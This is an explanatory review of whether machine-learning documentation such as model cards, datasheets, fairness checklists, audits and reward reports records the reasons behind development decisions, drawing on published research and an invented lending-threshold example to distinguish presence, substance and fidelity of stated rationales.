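# Do Model Cards, Datasheets, Checklists and Post-Mortems Record the Reasons Behind Machine-Learning Decisions?

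## What these documents are, and what it means to record a reason

Machine-learning documentation is what developers write about the data, models and products they build. A machine-learning model learns its rules from example data rather than getting them from a programmer, but people still make many choices around it: which records to leave out of the data, which kind of error to tolerate, at what score a bank refuses a loan, whether to launch. Such a choice is ethically significant when it shifts benefits, risks or errors from some people to others. Since the late 2010s, researchers and companies have proposed standard documents for describing this work, partly in the hope that outsiders can see why developers chose as they did and hold someone to account. For that, the documents must record a rationale, meaning the reasons for a choice, including the alternatives people considered and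 the trade-off they accepted.

### Four kinds of document

A model card is a structured document of one or two pages that an organisation publishes with a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The card describes the model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people, the data used to test it, ethical considerations and caveats. It is meant for a wide readership, from engineers and policymakers to the people a model affects, who might use the card to seek a remedy. It records "basic decisions and facts" that the organisation can share, and need not reveal proprietary training techniques. A system card is a similar but longer report that an AI company publishes with a major model, covering tests, risks and safeguards.

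A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the name from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics. The dataset's creators answer a list of questions, partly for its users and partly for themselves. Gebru and colleagues advise them to read all the questions before collecting any data and then answer them stage by stage, while the questions can still affect their decisions. For that reason, they did not want software to fill in the answers. They also ruled out treating a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

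A checklist is a list of items that a team must confirm or answer at set points in a project. Public bodies and companies have written such lists, which project staff complete mostly for their own organisation. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design the *AI Fairness Checklist*, which covers a project from the first planning meeting to monitoring after launch. They found that most earlier checklists used yes-or-no questions, which make a decision with many competing factors look like simple compliance. They thought a checklist might be most useful for prompting conversations that would otherwise not take place. Research venues use checklists too. At ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for computational linguistics,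 authors complete one for their reviewers and must justify any "No".

A post-mortem is a written account of a failure that covers what happened, why, and what will change. The organisation that ran the system usually writes it for its own engineers, and sometimes publishes a version for users, journalists and regulators. Unlike the writers of a release document, its writers know how the decision turned out, which helps them look for causes but also gives them a reason to defend the decision.

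Writing these documents can help the people who write them as well as inform readers. Raji and Yang (2019), in *ABOUT ML*, describe documentation as both an artifact and a process, and value the process because it makes people think about ethical implications at each step. Writing a document can therefore do good even if the document records no reasons. For example, a team answering a datasheet question might notice that its medical data leave out rural patients, collect more data, and then describe only the finished dataset. Reasons missing from a public document may also be written down elsewhere. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, and warn that published material may omit relevant details that internal files contain.

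### Accountability needs reasons as well as facts

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor, such as an official or a company, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, like a fine, or informal ones, like a ruined reputation. For Bovens, these consequences must be possible, but nobody has to impose them. This definition is narrower and easier to check than the everyday use of the word, which is often a loose term for good conduct.

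Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. A model card that a company publishes voluntarily meets few of the conditions. It fulfils no obligation and is addressed to no particular forum, and most readers can neither question the company nor impose consequences on it. The card may still be important evidence once a regulator or court with those powers uses it.

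The forum wants reasons as well as facts because the same conduct can be judged differently depending on the reason behind it. Suppose a regulator learns that a lender refuses every applicant whose predicted chance of default exceeds 50 percent. The regulator still does not know whether the lender uses that figure to maximise profit, to stay well clear of legal trouble, or because it was the software's default setting and nobody changed it. A regulator might argue with the first explanation, accept the second, and treat the third as negligence. The political scientist Johan Olsen's definition, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, accordingly has the forum assess "conduct and reasons given".

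Accountability in Bovens's sense requires the actor to answer after the fact. The facts about a decision often survive in the system itself, but the reasons survive only if somebody kept them. Winecoff and Bogen make this point about the development process in general. They advise documenting it while the work is going on, because nobody can deduce it from the finished components and it may be very hard to reconstruct later. A contemporaneous record is one made when the team took the decision.

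### Why a model's workings do not explain its design

Making models easier to inspect may not remove the need for documentation. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that it would leave the most important question unanswered. They call a model inscrutable when people cannot follow its rules even with full access to them. A model is nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot see why those rules should hold. Better inspection tools help people follow the rules, but don't explain why the rules should hold.

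They illustrate the limit with a model that researchers trained to predict complications from pneumonia. It had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see the mistake and work out its source. Asthma patients went to hospital sooner and received faster, more intensive treatment, so more of them survived. Inspecting the model worked here because the people inspecting it already knew about asthma. If the model had instead tied survival to skin cancer, a doctor would have had no intuitive explanation to test the rule against, and could not have told from the rule alone whether it was an accident of the data or a real discovery.

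Selbst and Barocas conclude that anyone who wants to know why a model's rules are what they are must look at how people built and used it, including which values and constraints shaped the problem, how these entered the model, and how its outputs feed into final decisions. A lender that wants to avoid losses may train its model to predict default, while one that wants profit may train it to predict profit per applicant. Lenders may also use predictions differently. One may automatically refuse anyone above a 50 percent chance of default, while a credit union with a community mission might send everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. Both lenders could use the same model, so inspecting it would not reveal this difference.

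Selbst and Barocas illustrate the practical value of documentation with an imagined lawsuit. Black applicants sue a lender whose scoring model uses social media data and refuses them more often than white applicants. The lead engineer, asked in court what social media has to do with creditworthiness, can answer only that the two are linked in the data. A record of the development process could let her say more. It might show that her team built one version with the social media data and another without, and that the version with the data had the smaller racial disparity. Or it might show that more intuitive measures would have performed as well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas don't think either answer would necessarily win the case, but they argue that a court should be able to weigh them. For that, the documentation has to cover the options the team rejected as well as the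 one it chose, with reasons for both.

This is a good argument for keeping records, but it mostly assumes that the records are honest. Selbst and Barocas warn in a footnote that the engineer could offer the court a plausible story about why social media predicts default (perhaps people befriend others with similar finances), knowing that it may have little to do with what drives the model. A team can invent a story about its own choices just as easily, and once a written reason can help win a lawsuit, the team has a motive to write one that a court would like.

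### Provenance, traceability and justification

Engineers use several terms for records that trace a system's origins, and these terms are easy to confuse. Provenance concerns where a thing came from. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording how data flow into, through and out of the decisions that a chain of connected systems makes, so that an investigator can find out which organisation owes an explanation, and to whom.

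Traceability concerns the relationships between things, such as a requirement and a piece of code, or a test and a release. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) defines it more broadly as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in enough detail to explain why the system behaves as it does. The records should lead to the human decisions behind the mechanism. Kroll compared what AI principles and policy documents from around the world require for traceability with the tools available to practitioners, and found gaps between the two.

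Justification concerns whether the evidence available at the time supported the step. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, points out that this is the only one of the three questions that can be answered "no". A history of where something came from is still a history even if it ends in a bad decision. Azarang describes an automated release process that approved a new version of an AI system based on its test results. In all fourteen evidence records, the field identifying what the tests had examined was empty. Nothing tied the results to the version that the process had approved, so they could not support the approval.

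Azarang's check is deliberately mechanical. It compares a release's records with one another and does not assess whether the person who approved the release thought about it or just clicked. So a release may pass the check, with evidence that supports it, even though it went ahead for reasons that appear nowhere in its records.

### Presence, substance and fidelity

A written record of a decision can fall short on presence, substance or fidelity. Presence is whether the record gives a reason at all. Substance is whether the reason is specific to the case. Fidelity is whether the stated reason is the one that actually moved the people who decided.

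An invented lender uses a model to predict each applicant's chance of default. The team has to choose the threshold above which the lender refuses a loan, and it is considering 20 percent and 15 percent. It tests both on the records of past borrowers. For every 10,000 applications, a 20 percent threshold produces 7,000 loans, of which 350 default (5 percent). A 15 percent threshold produces 6,200 loans, of which 214 default (about 3.5 percent). The stricter threshold therefore turns away 800 more people, of whom 136 would have defaulted and 664 would have repaid.

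The bank that funds the lender has capped defaults at 4 percent of loans. At the meeting, the finance director points to the cap, and the team settles on 15 percent. Nobody mentions borrowers' welfare. Afterwards, a team member writes one sentence for the model card. Here are four versions of it.

| Sentence in the model card | Presence | Substance | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The decision threshold is 15 percent." | Fails | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |
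| "We chose the threshold to balance risk against access to credit." | Passes | Fails | Too vague to test |
| "We chose 15 percent over 20 to keep people out of debts they cannot repay, at the cost of refusing 664 more applicants per 10,000 who would have repaid." | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| "We chose 15 percent over 20 because our funder caps defaults at 4 percent, at the cost of refusing 664 more applicants per 10,000 who would have repaid." | Passes | Passes | Passes |

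A rough test of whether a sentence gives a substantive reason is whether it would fit a different decision equally well. The line about balancing risk against access would fit any lender and any threshold, so it doesn't explain this one. The sentence about unaffordable debts would not fit elsewhere, because it names the rejected alternative and gives the number of people harmed. A reader could reasonably take it for a model of candour.

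To judge whether a recorded reason is faithful, it helps to ask what the team would have done in different circumstances. If the team would have chosen 20 percent had the bank set its cap at 6 percent, the cap was the actual reason. If it would have kept to 15 percent anyway, it had some other reason. In real meetings, people may have different reasons for the same choice. The finance director might have cared about the cap while a data scientist privately worried about over-indebted borrowers, and either concern would have been enough. A faithful record would then include both concerns or say whose view decided the matter.

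A card that gives the wrong reason for a threshold can mislead its readers even if the evidence supports the threshold. A refused applicant who reads about unaffordable debts will try to prove that she can afford the loan, when the rule she needs to challenge is the bank's cap. If the bank relaxes the cap next year, a regulator who believed the card will not expect the threshold to move. For some purposes the reason may not matter. A court that only wants to know whether a less harmful threshold would have served the lender equally well can work largely from the test results.

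The false sentence and the true one contain the same threshold, the same alternative and the same 664 people. A reader could rerun every test on the model and find no error in either. They differ only over what happened at the meeting, and to check that, the reader needs a second source, such as minutes, messages, interviews with those present, or testimony. Selbst and Barocas list the tools a lawsuit provides for this, including subpoenas for documents and the questioning of witnesses under oath. Outside a lawsuit or an official inquiry, few readers of a model card have anything comparable.

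Second sources also differ in strength. Azarang notes that auditing standards treat inquiry, or asking people, as weak evidence that an auditor should combine with inspecting records or redoing the work. An engineer interviewed a year later may repeat the sentence on the card, and people misreport their own reasons even when trying to be honest. A message sent during the meeting is better evidence because its writer could not yet know which complaints would follow, though a careful writer may already have had lawyers in mind. Where no second source survives, fidelity is undetermined. The stated reason may well be true, but we can't establish that from how detailed or sensible it is.

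## What model cards, datasheets and checklists ask developers to explain

Documentation templates contain questions about facts, such as the score at which a lender refuses a loan, and questions about reasons, such as why the lender chose that score. A developer who answers only the factual questions can produce a long, accurate document that gives no reasons. How well a template records reasons therefore depends partly on which decisions it asks developers to explain, and on whether it also asks what options they rejected and who made the choice.

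### The questions in a model card

Mitchell and colleagues divide the model card into nine sections and suggest questions for each. Sorted into facts and reasons, the questions look like this:

| Section | Facts to give | Reasons to give |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | None |
| Intended use | Uses, users, uses to avoid | Why the model exists |
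| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | How the developers identified these factors, and why they report results for some and not others |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Why these measures rather than others, and why these thresholds |
| Evaluation data | Datasets used for testing, and how the developers prepared them | Why these datasets |
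| Training data | The same as for evaluation data if possible, otherwise basic figures on the groups in the data | Why these datasets, if the developer can share that much |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | None |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, risks, mitigations, especially worrying uses | None |
| Caveats and recommendations | Further tests needed, groups missing from the tests, advice to users | None |

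Nearly all the reasons in the right-hand column concern testing. The main exception is the decision threshold, which can determine who gets a loan or a medical scan. For models that sort cases into classes, Mitchell and colleagues also recommend listing every error rate and explaining which ones the developers prioritised. In their example of surveillance, the people watching may want the system to miss nobody, while the people being watched may want few false alarms, so an honest explanation would show whose interests the developers put first.

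Developers are asked about alternatives only for performance measures, where they explain why they selected these measures "over other measures". A developer can explain a threshold or a test dataset without naming anything else the team considered.

Mitchell and colleagues want the ethics section to show the ethical considerations that went into development, and they suggest mentioning any review by an external board or testing with a particular community. However, their specific questions are about the model and its risks. A developer can list a sensitive attribute, a possible harm and a mitigation without saying who accepted the remaining risk, which stronger mitigation the team rejected, or whether anyone objected. Mitchell and colleagues advise developers who cannot determine a risk to note that they considered it and that it remains unknown, but a team that gave the risk no thought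 could write the same thing.

The card also has no place for the reasons behind a launch. Mitchell and colleagues expect a careful review to establish that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the risks before anyone releases the model with its card. The card contains some of the evidence such a review would use, but it has no questions about the review itself.

Some requests for reasons are also easy to miss. Mitchell and colleagues provide a short summary of the template, made up mostly of headings. A developer working from it sees "Decision thresholds" but not the question about why the team chose them. "Motivation", under evaluation data, is the only heading in the summary's testing sections that calls for a reason.

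Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubt that cards can soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, whether deliberate or accidental, so they recommend using cards alongside other checks, such as third-party audits. Their warning concerns test results, but it applies even more to reasons, which nobody can check by rerunning the model.

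### What the two example cards explain

The first of Mitchell and colleagues' two example cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its developers trained it on part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and tested it on another part. The card's explanation for this choice of test data is "Chosen as a basic proof-of-concept." Readers can take this as a warning not to treat the test as evidence about everyday use, but the same explanation would fit almost any convenient dataset. It leaves out which other collections the developers considered, and why photographs of celebrities are a good test for a model meant particularly for younger audiences.

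The card is more informative about which groups the developers tested. It lists gender, age, race and skin type among the factors that could affect performance, because face technology has had problems with them before. It then reports results only for gender and age, explaining that no public dataset of smiles had the other labels. This reason is specific, and a reader could check it by looking for such a dataset. It also shows that the available labels determined for which groups the developers measured errors. The card doesn't explain why they didn't add the missing labels themselves.

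The card reports all results at a threshold of 0.5, "where all error types" fall between 0.04 and 0.14. The wording doesn't make clear whether the developers chose 0.5 because the errors were similar there, or used it because it is a common default and noticed the similarity afterwards.

The card's ethical considerations section states that the faces belong to public figures and that the developers inferred no new information about them. The reasoning is presumably that celebrities have less to lose from appearing in a dataset. The card doesn't include that argument, so it doesn't address objections to it either.

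The second card describes a model that scores online comments by how likely people are to find them toxic. Jigsaw developed it in 2017 for a service called Perspective API. According to the card, the model does not use a user's history "because of privacy considerations", and the card lists privacy among the five values that guide the service. The reader learns what the developers decided and the value they cited, and can work out the alternative. The card doesn't record whether Jigsaw built a version that used people's histories, how much more accurate that version was, or whether the team considered a compromise such as asking users for permission. Leaving out user history may also have made the product simpler to build, but readers can't tell from the card how much that mattered.

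The best explanation in either card concerns the toxicity model's test data. It includes everything a rationale needs: the choice, the alternative, the problem with the alternative and the drawback of the choice. The developers made artificial comments by inserting words for different groups, such as "gay", into template sentences. They did this because real comments that mention certain groups are disproportionately toxic, and with artificial comments they could make sure that each group appeared in both toxic and harmless sentences. The developers also acknowledge that the artificial comments cover only a small set of very specific cases.

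But that is again a decision about testing. The same card shows that the first version of the model performed badly on comments containing "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and that the fifth version treated groups more equally. Someone whose harmless comment the first version marked as toxic would want to know what Jigsaw knew at launch and why it thought the model was ready. The card gives results for both versions but doesn't describe either launch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that teams might find such biases earlier if they routinely made cards for their launches.

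### Datasheets and the reasons for leaving data out

The questions in a datasheet cover the stages of a dataset's life in order, from the motivation for creating it through collection and cleaning to distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues objected to automating the answers because they wanted the questions to make creators reflect on their assumptions and on possible harms.

*Datasheets for Datasets* reports that its questions were reworded to discourage a plain "yes" or "no" after a draft was tested with product teams at two large American technology companies. Many questions still begin in a yes-or-no form and then ask for a description if the answer is "yes". For example, a creator who confirms that the data contain confidential material has to describe it, but one who answers "no" need not explain how the team reached that conclusion. A few questions do follow up on a "no".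 If a sample does not represent the larger population, for instance, the creator should explain why.

The datasheet also includes questions about why the dataset was created, why any information is missing, and why any recommended split into training and test data was chosen. Gebru and colleagues included a question about who paid for the work to make funding interests visible. Knowing the funder can help readers to doubt a stated reason, although the funder's name is not itself a reason.

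The datasheet questions do not always require creators to explain deliberate exclusions. The request to explain missing information excludes anything the creators removed on purpose. A later question covers the removal of records during cleaning but requires only a description. If a hospital dropped every record from one of its clinics, its datasheet could report the deletion accurately without explaining whether the records were unreliable, expensive to process or embarrassing. The question about unrepresentative samples may prompt the hospital to give its reason, but only if the hospital recognises that the deletion made its sample unrepresentative.

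Gebru and colleagues originally included a separate section on legal and ethical considerations in datasheets. They removed it and spread its questions through the stages of the project because product teams tended to avoid the questions when they appeared together. Model cards have a separate ethics section, which may be equally easy to skip. On the advice of outside lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones, so that creators would not have to make legal judgements. A creator now reports whether people consented and what wording they saw. Creators are probably more likely to answer these questions, but they don't have to explain why they thought the arrangement was acceptable.

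Gebru and colleagues completed one of their sample datasheets from published sources, years after the dataset's release. It describes Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs that researchers released in 2007 for work on face recognition. They picked this dataset largely because its creators had documented it unusually well, and they could describe in detail how the creators detected faces, removed duplicates and assigned names. But they answered "Unknown" when asked whether anyone had conducted an ethical review or analysed the dataset's effect on the people in it. On consent, they wrote that people had not given it, and that the pictures and captions were already public. Since other people wrote this answer more than a decade later, we can't tell from it whether the original team reasoned that way or never discussed consent.

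### A checklist that avoids simple ticks

The *AI Fairness Checklist* covers more of a team's deliberations. Madaio and colleagues conducted 14 interviews and wrote a first draft based on existing checklists and research. They revised it over two rounds of workshops, in which practitioners marked which items would be easy or difficult for their teams and suggested changes. The final version has six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. The practitioners wanted the items to fit into meetings their teams already held, so each stage includes suggested times to discuss them, such as a design review or a decision about whether to proceed.

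The practitioners worried most about box-ticking. One compared the idea with security checklists, which had led people to believe their software was safe once they had ticked everything. Another thought any item with a numerical target would be easy to game. A third pointed out that companies reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing. There was a precedent in aviation, where pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items or ran them together when they thought other checks already covered them.

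Madaio and colleagues responded by leaving out fixed fairness targets and using verbs such as "scrutinize" and "define". A team has to decide for itself what fairness requires and how much deviation it will accept. This makes it harder to satisfy the checklist with a number, but also harder to detect superficial effort, because a completed item doesn't show how long the team spent on it.

Some checklist items require written reasons. The version published by Madaio and colleagues includes the instruction to "document why" sixteen times. Usually the team should first revise the system to reduce a harm. If it can't, it should record why, add a plan for dealing with the harm, and consider abandoning development. The team therefore has to give reasons when it knows about a harm and continues anyway, which is when an affected person would most want them. But the instruction applies only when a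 revision is "not possible", so a team that believes it has solved the problem doesn't have to explain anything. If a team could remove a harm by delaying the product for six months, it has to decide whether that counts as impossible.

The checklist also includes topics that the model card omits. At the first stage, teams should consider who will gain and lose power, which benefits they would sacrifice to prevent harm, and whether any group would prefer that the system not exist, including what alternatives that group would prefer and why. According to the introduction, teams should document their priorities and trade-offs. These items could produce a record of objections and rejected options, though most only require the team to consider the matter. The launch stage covers benchmarks, complaints, shutdown procedures and prohibited uses. None of its items requires the team to record why it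 decided to launch or who approved the decision.

Madaio and colleagues published the checklist before trying it on working projects, and they expected teams to adapt it. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, studied how practitioners do this, because general-purpose resources may not be specific enough for people to use. Adapting an item may produce more specific reasons, but it also gives the team some control over which questions it has to answer.

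### Writing down reasons before training a model

Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, proposed a method that puts reasons at the centre. They distinguish a trained model from the program that produces it, and argue that people design the model indirectly through their choices about that program. Developers answer eight questions, recording a choice and a justification each time:

1. What should the model achieve?
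2. What are good examples of the desired behaviour?
3. Which features of the examples are relevant?
4. What kinds of pattern should the model use, and how complex are they?
5. How will the developers compare competing models?
6. How will they search for the best one?
7. How should the output be presented?
8. How will they evaluate the model in its actual context of use?

The developers write down what they expect before they see how the model behaves. Enni and Assent compare this with preregistration, in which scientists publish the plan for an experiment before running it. A reason recorded in advance is useful to critics because it can turn out to be mistaken. For instance, developers had assumed that a common type of image model recognises objects by building up increasingly complex shapes, but later experiments found that such models relied heavily on texture. If a team had recorded the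 assumption about shapes as its reason for choosing the model, readers would know that the justification had failed.

Enni and Assent demonstrate the method with an invented project to sort pictures from social media. The developers choose ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures, because it is one of the largest available and they expect it to resemble the pictures the model will process. They add mirror images of the pictures because a reflected object still belongs to the same class. These reasons are specific, and some can be tested.

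The example also shows that a development team could write sensible, detailed justifications for its model after finishing it. Enni and Assent did much the same for a design that closely follows somebody else's. They modelled the project on AlexNet, a well-known image classifier that other researchers built, and they state that the deliberations are their own and purely illustrative. The method protects against justifications written afterwards only if the team dates its answers and keeps the earlier versions.

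The eight questions are also mainly technical. Enni and Assent discuss ethical matters, noting that developers should account for the relative importance of different errors and justify their measure of fairness. But none of the questions covers who might suffer from the errors, which alternatives the team rejected, or whether it should release the model. In the worked example, the developers report the most probable class for each picture because the system needs a single answer. That is probably enough for holiday photographs, but in a medical system the same choice of output could determine which patients a doctor sees.

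### Asking the people who made the decisions

All these templates rely on developers to describe their own reasoning. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) instead gives part of the job to internal auditors, who work for the same organisation but examine the product separately from the team that builds it. The audit takes place before launch and has five stages. The auditors first define its scope and review the ethics of the proposed use. Next they map the people and systems involved, collect the existing documents, and test the product. Finally, they compare the results with the organisation's declared principles and help plan remedies.

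Two parts of the audit directly concern the reasons for decisions. During the mapping stage, the auditors list who worked on the project and what each person contributed, so that later investigators know whom to ask. They also interview people close to the development work and try to uncover assumptions that the performance figures don't show. Raji and colleagues give the example of choosing between false positives and false negatives. They argue that nobody can explain such a choice without stating the values of the organisation, the team or even the individual engineer.

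The auditors then put the records into an algorithmic design history file. Raji and colleagues took this idea from medical devices, whose makers must keep a file showing how they developed and checked each product. The auditors' file should let someone reconstruct a project's key decisions and events. Together with the interviews, it would provide a second source for checking a model card, recorded while people still remembered what happened.

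Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit with two imaginary clients. One wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth, and the auditors start from the model card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote. They consider the product as well as the model, and notice that the booth may fail people with autism or people from cultures in which smiling for a photograph is unusual. They might recommend better training data and a camera that customers can also operate without the detector. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family, and a child may die if a case is missed, so the audit could lead the company to cancel the project. In both cases the audit produces a recommendation with reasons, including reasons against going ahead.

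However, the sample documents that Raji and colleagues published for the photo booth leave out the most relevant records: interview transcripts, a design history file and the final summary report. They show which topics the auditors should cover, but not what a good record of a disputed decision would look like.

Internal auditors may also lack independence. Raji and colleagues admit that these auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can become a way to manage its reputation. When documents are missing, auditors may write them retrospectively or require the team to do so, which mixes later explanations with records from the time. Outsiders may never see either unless the company shares them.

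### Recording why a system changed

A document that is completed only once will eventually be out of date. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) presents a form that developers update as a system changes. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward, and the designers decide what earns the reward. Gilbert and colleagues also apply the form to other systems that developers repeatedly retrain, including chatbots. An earlier proposal, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), emphasised writing such a report before deployment so that the people affected could discuss what the system should pursue.

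Gilbert and colleagues complain that model cards don't record why developers chose a learning algorithm, what they expect from it, or what evidence would challenge their assumptions. Their own form covers much of this. Developers must justify using a system that learns from data by contrasting it with alternatives, such as hand-written rules. They should explain why they chose each performance measure and where it came from. If they monitor something, such as differences between demographic groups, but leave it out of the reward, they should explain why. They should also state whose interests they do not intend to take into account.

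The most distinctive part is a changelog, in which developers record each update, when they made it and why. This can help with fidelity as well as presence. The invented lender's model card attributed its 15 percent threshold to concern for borrowers, when the actual reason was a cap imposed by its funder. If the funder relaxed the cap and the lender moved to 20 percent, the lender would have to explain the change. It could mention the cap, which would contradict its earlier explanation, or make up another reason. In either case, a regulator who compared the date of the new threshold with the date the cap was relaxed would have grounds for suspicion. If the lender simply replaced its model card, the regulator would have no such record to check.

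*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes the form's prompts as "forcing AI designers to detail their motivations", but the form works only if designers agree to complete it and keep it up to date. Gilbert and colleagues tried it on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, using public documents and information from its designers. The exercise raised good questions for a launch record about which results would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. But outside researchers compiled the report with the designers' help, so it is weaker evidence that a company would volunteer its reasons.

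### The questions that teams found hardest

For *Data Cards* (2022), Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson worked with 12 teams at a large technology company over two years to produce 22 cards describing datasets. They combined the teams' recurring questions into a template with 31 themes, including the motivations for creating a dataset, the criteria for including or excluding data, and the risks and trade-offs of using the dataset.

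Data Cards arrange questions at three levels of detail, named after optical instruments. For sensitive information about people, a "telescope" question asks whether the dataset contains attributes such as race or religion. A "periscope" question asks whether the team collected each attribute intentionally or someone could infer it from other data. A "microscope" question asks why the team included the attribute and how this might affect the dataset's use. Because the request for a reason follows two factual questions about the same attribute, developers would find it difficult to answer with a general statement about the whole dataset.

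Teams found the microscope questions the hardest because they had to put into words knowledge they had never stated. Telescope questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. Pushkarna and colleagues found that the detailed answers helped readers and creators assess risks and plan how to reduce them. Readers welcomed some automation, such as for charts and tables, but many strongly opposed it for answers containing assumptions or rationales. This supports Gebru and colleagues' position on datasheets, at least for the questions about reasons.

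Readers also drew out explanations that the template alone had not. One team had labelled people in photographs by apparent age, and nearly 40 percent of the labels were "unknown". Internal reviewers couldn't tell from the card whether this was acceptable. Their questions led to the explanation that such levels were fairly typical for this kind of data, and that about 30 percent of the boxes drawn around people covered less than 1 percent of the picture. The team then added a section on the boxes. Another team spent about 20 hours on a card for a set of biographies meant to test translation. While working on it, the team reconsidered several design decisions, and it used the card to justify leaving out non-binary people and some of the data it had collected. Both teams started their cards after creating the datasets, which made the work feel like an extra burden. The second team said some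 of the feedback would have been more useful at the design stage.

Pushkarna and colleagues asked reviewers to rate finished cards from "Poor" to "Outstanding" on several dimensions and to support each rating with evidence. One dimension, accountability, covers whether the card shows reasoning and systematic decision-making by the dataset's creators. This rewards cards for the substance of their explanations, but the reviewers had not worked on the datasets, so they could rate a persuasive invented explanation as highly as a true one.

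Even with this much support, some teams took shortcuts. They copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, and carried over answers that were wrong for their own data. They deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, which made it hard to restore any that later proved relevant. When they were unsure of an answer, they wrote "N/A", so readers could not tell whether the question did not apply or the team did not know the answer.

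## What published model cards and datasheets contain

Researchers audit published documents to check whether developers explain what the templates say they should. They collect a sample, decide what to look for, and count how often they find it. Most of the audits below used documents from 2022 and 2023, many of them from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models and datasets. The audits are good evidence of how developers adopted the templates in the first few years, but weaker evidence of what developers write in 2026.

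### Most models and datasets had no card

On 4 July 2022, Hugging Face hosted 55,280 models and 6,758 datasets. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 39.62 percent of the models and 28.48 percent of the datasets had a card with any text in it. Most models and datasets therefore had no card text that could record the reasons behind decisions.

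The gap looks smaller when models are weighted by downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied the same site as it stood on 1 October 2022, when it had grown to 74,970 models. Only 32,111, about 43 percent, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

Liang and colleagues then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. They found a training section in 74.3 percent of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4 percent and an evaluation section in 15.4 percent. The training sections mostly contained the settings, data and procedure that an engineer would need to repeat the work. A keyword search can't show whether developers also explained why they chose those data.

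Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were fuller, and 39 percent of them had a section on limitations. Of those sections, 89.2 percent contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". A disclaimer warns users and may protect the developer, but it doesn't explain why the developer released the model with that limitation.

### An audit with 22 yes-or-no questions

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) compared 132 published documents with the model card proposal. The sample included 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub and 28 from companies. The other 30 were GitHub documents whose writers did not claim to follow the proposal, included for comparison.

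The researchers first tried to judge how well each document covered a topic, such as whether it described the model's scope accurately and clearly. Their raters disagreed too often, so they switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a document contained a kind of information. Agreement in the second round of trials was still only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They clarified the three most disputed questions and reached 0.73 on those. One researcher then rated the whole sample.

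For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents contained an answer. The four exceptions were the type of model, its date or version, its intended uses, and the kind of input it was meant for. Only 32 percent of the documents described uses to avoid, and 35 percent included some discussion of bias or ethics. Under 10 percent described the developers' process for handling ethical issues, and under 10 percent gave measurements to support their statements about ethics.

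The question about the process is the closest to a request for a rationale, because a developer who describes how the team handled an ethical issue will usually have to mention some of its choices. But a rater could answer "yes" even if the description was short or unconvincing, so the share of documents that explain those choices well must be even lower.

Other audits produced very different figures for ethics:

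| Audit | Documents | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 Hugging Face model cards, July 2022 | A section on ethical considerations | 0.3% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 Hugging Face model cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations, which may cover bias | 17.4% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, published 2023 | Any discussion of bias or ethics | 35% |

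These results are compatible because Bhat and colleagues' 35 percent comes almost entirely from companies and from GitHub developers who had chosen to write a model card. Only one of the Hugging Face cards they read discussed ethics or bias. Hugging Face labels every model's description a "model card", whatever its developer wrote. On average, those descriptions contained about as much information as the GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards. Bhat and colleagues concluded that promoting the format was not enough, and built DocML, a tool that prompts developers while they work.

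### Ethics statements that would fit any model

Some documents that pass a yes-or-no check still explain very little. Bhat and colleagues cite a Salesforce model card whose writers said they tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model". The card contains no rationale for this choice. It also leaves out which data counted as demographic, whether the company's data collection introduced other biases, and whether anyone checked the model for fairness.

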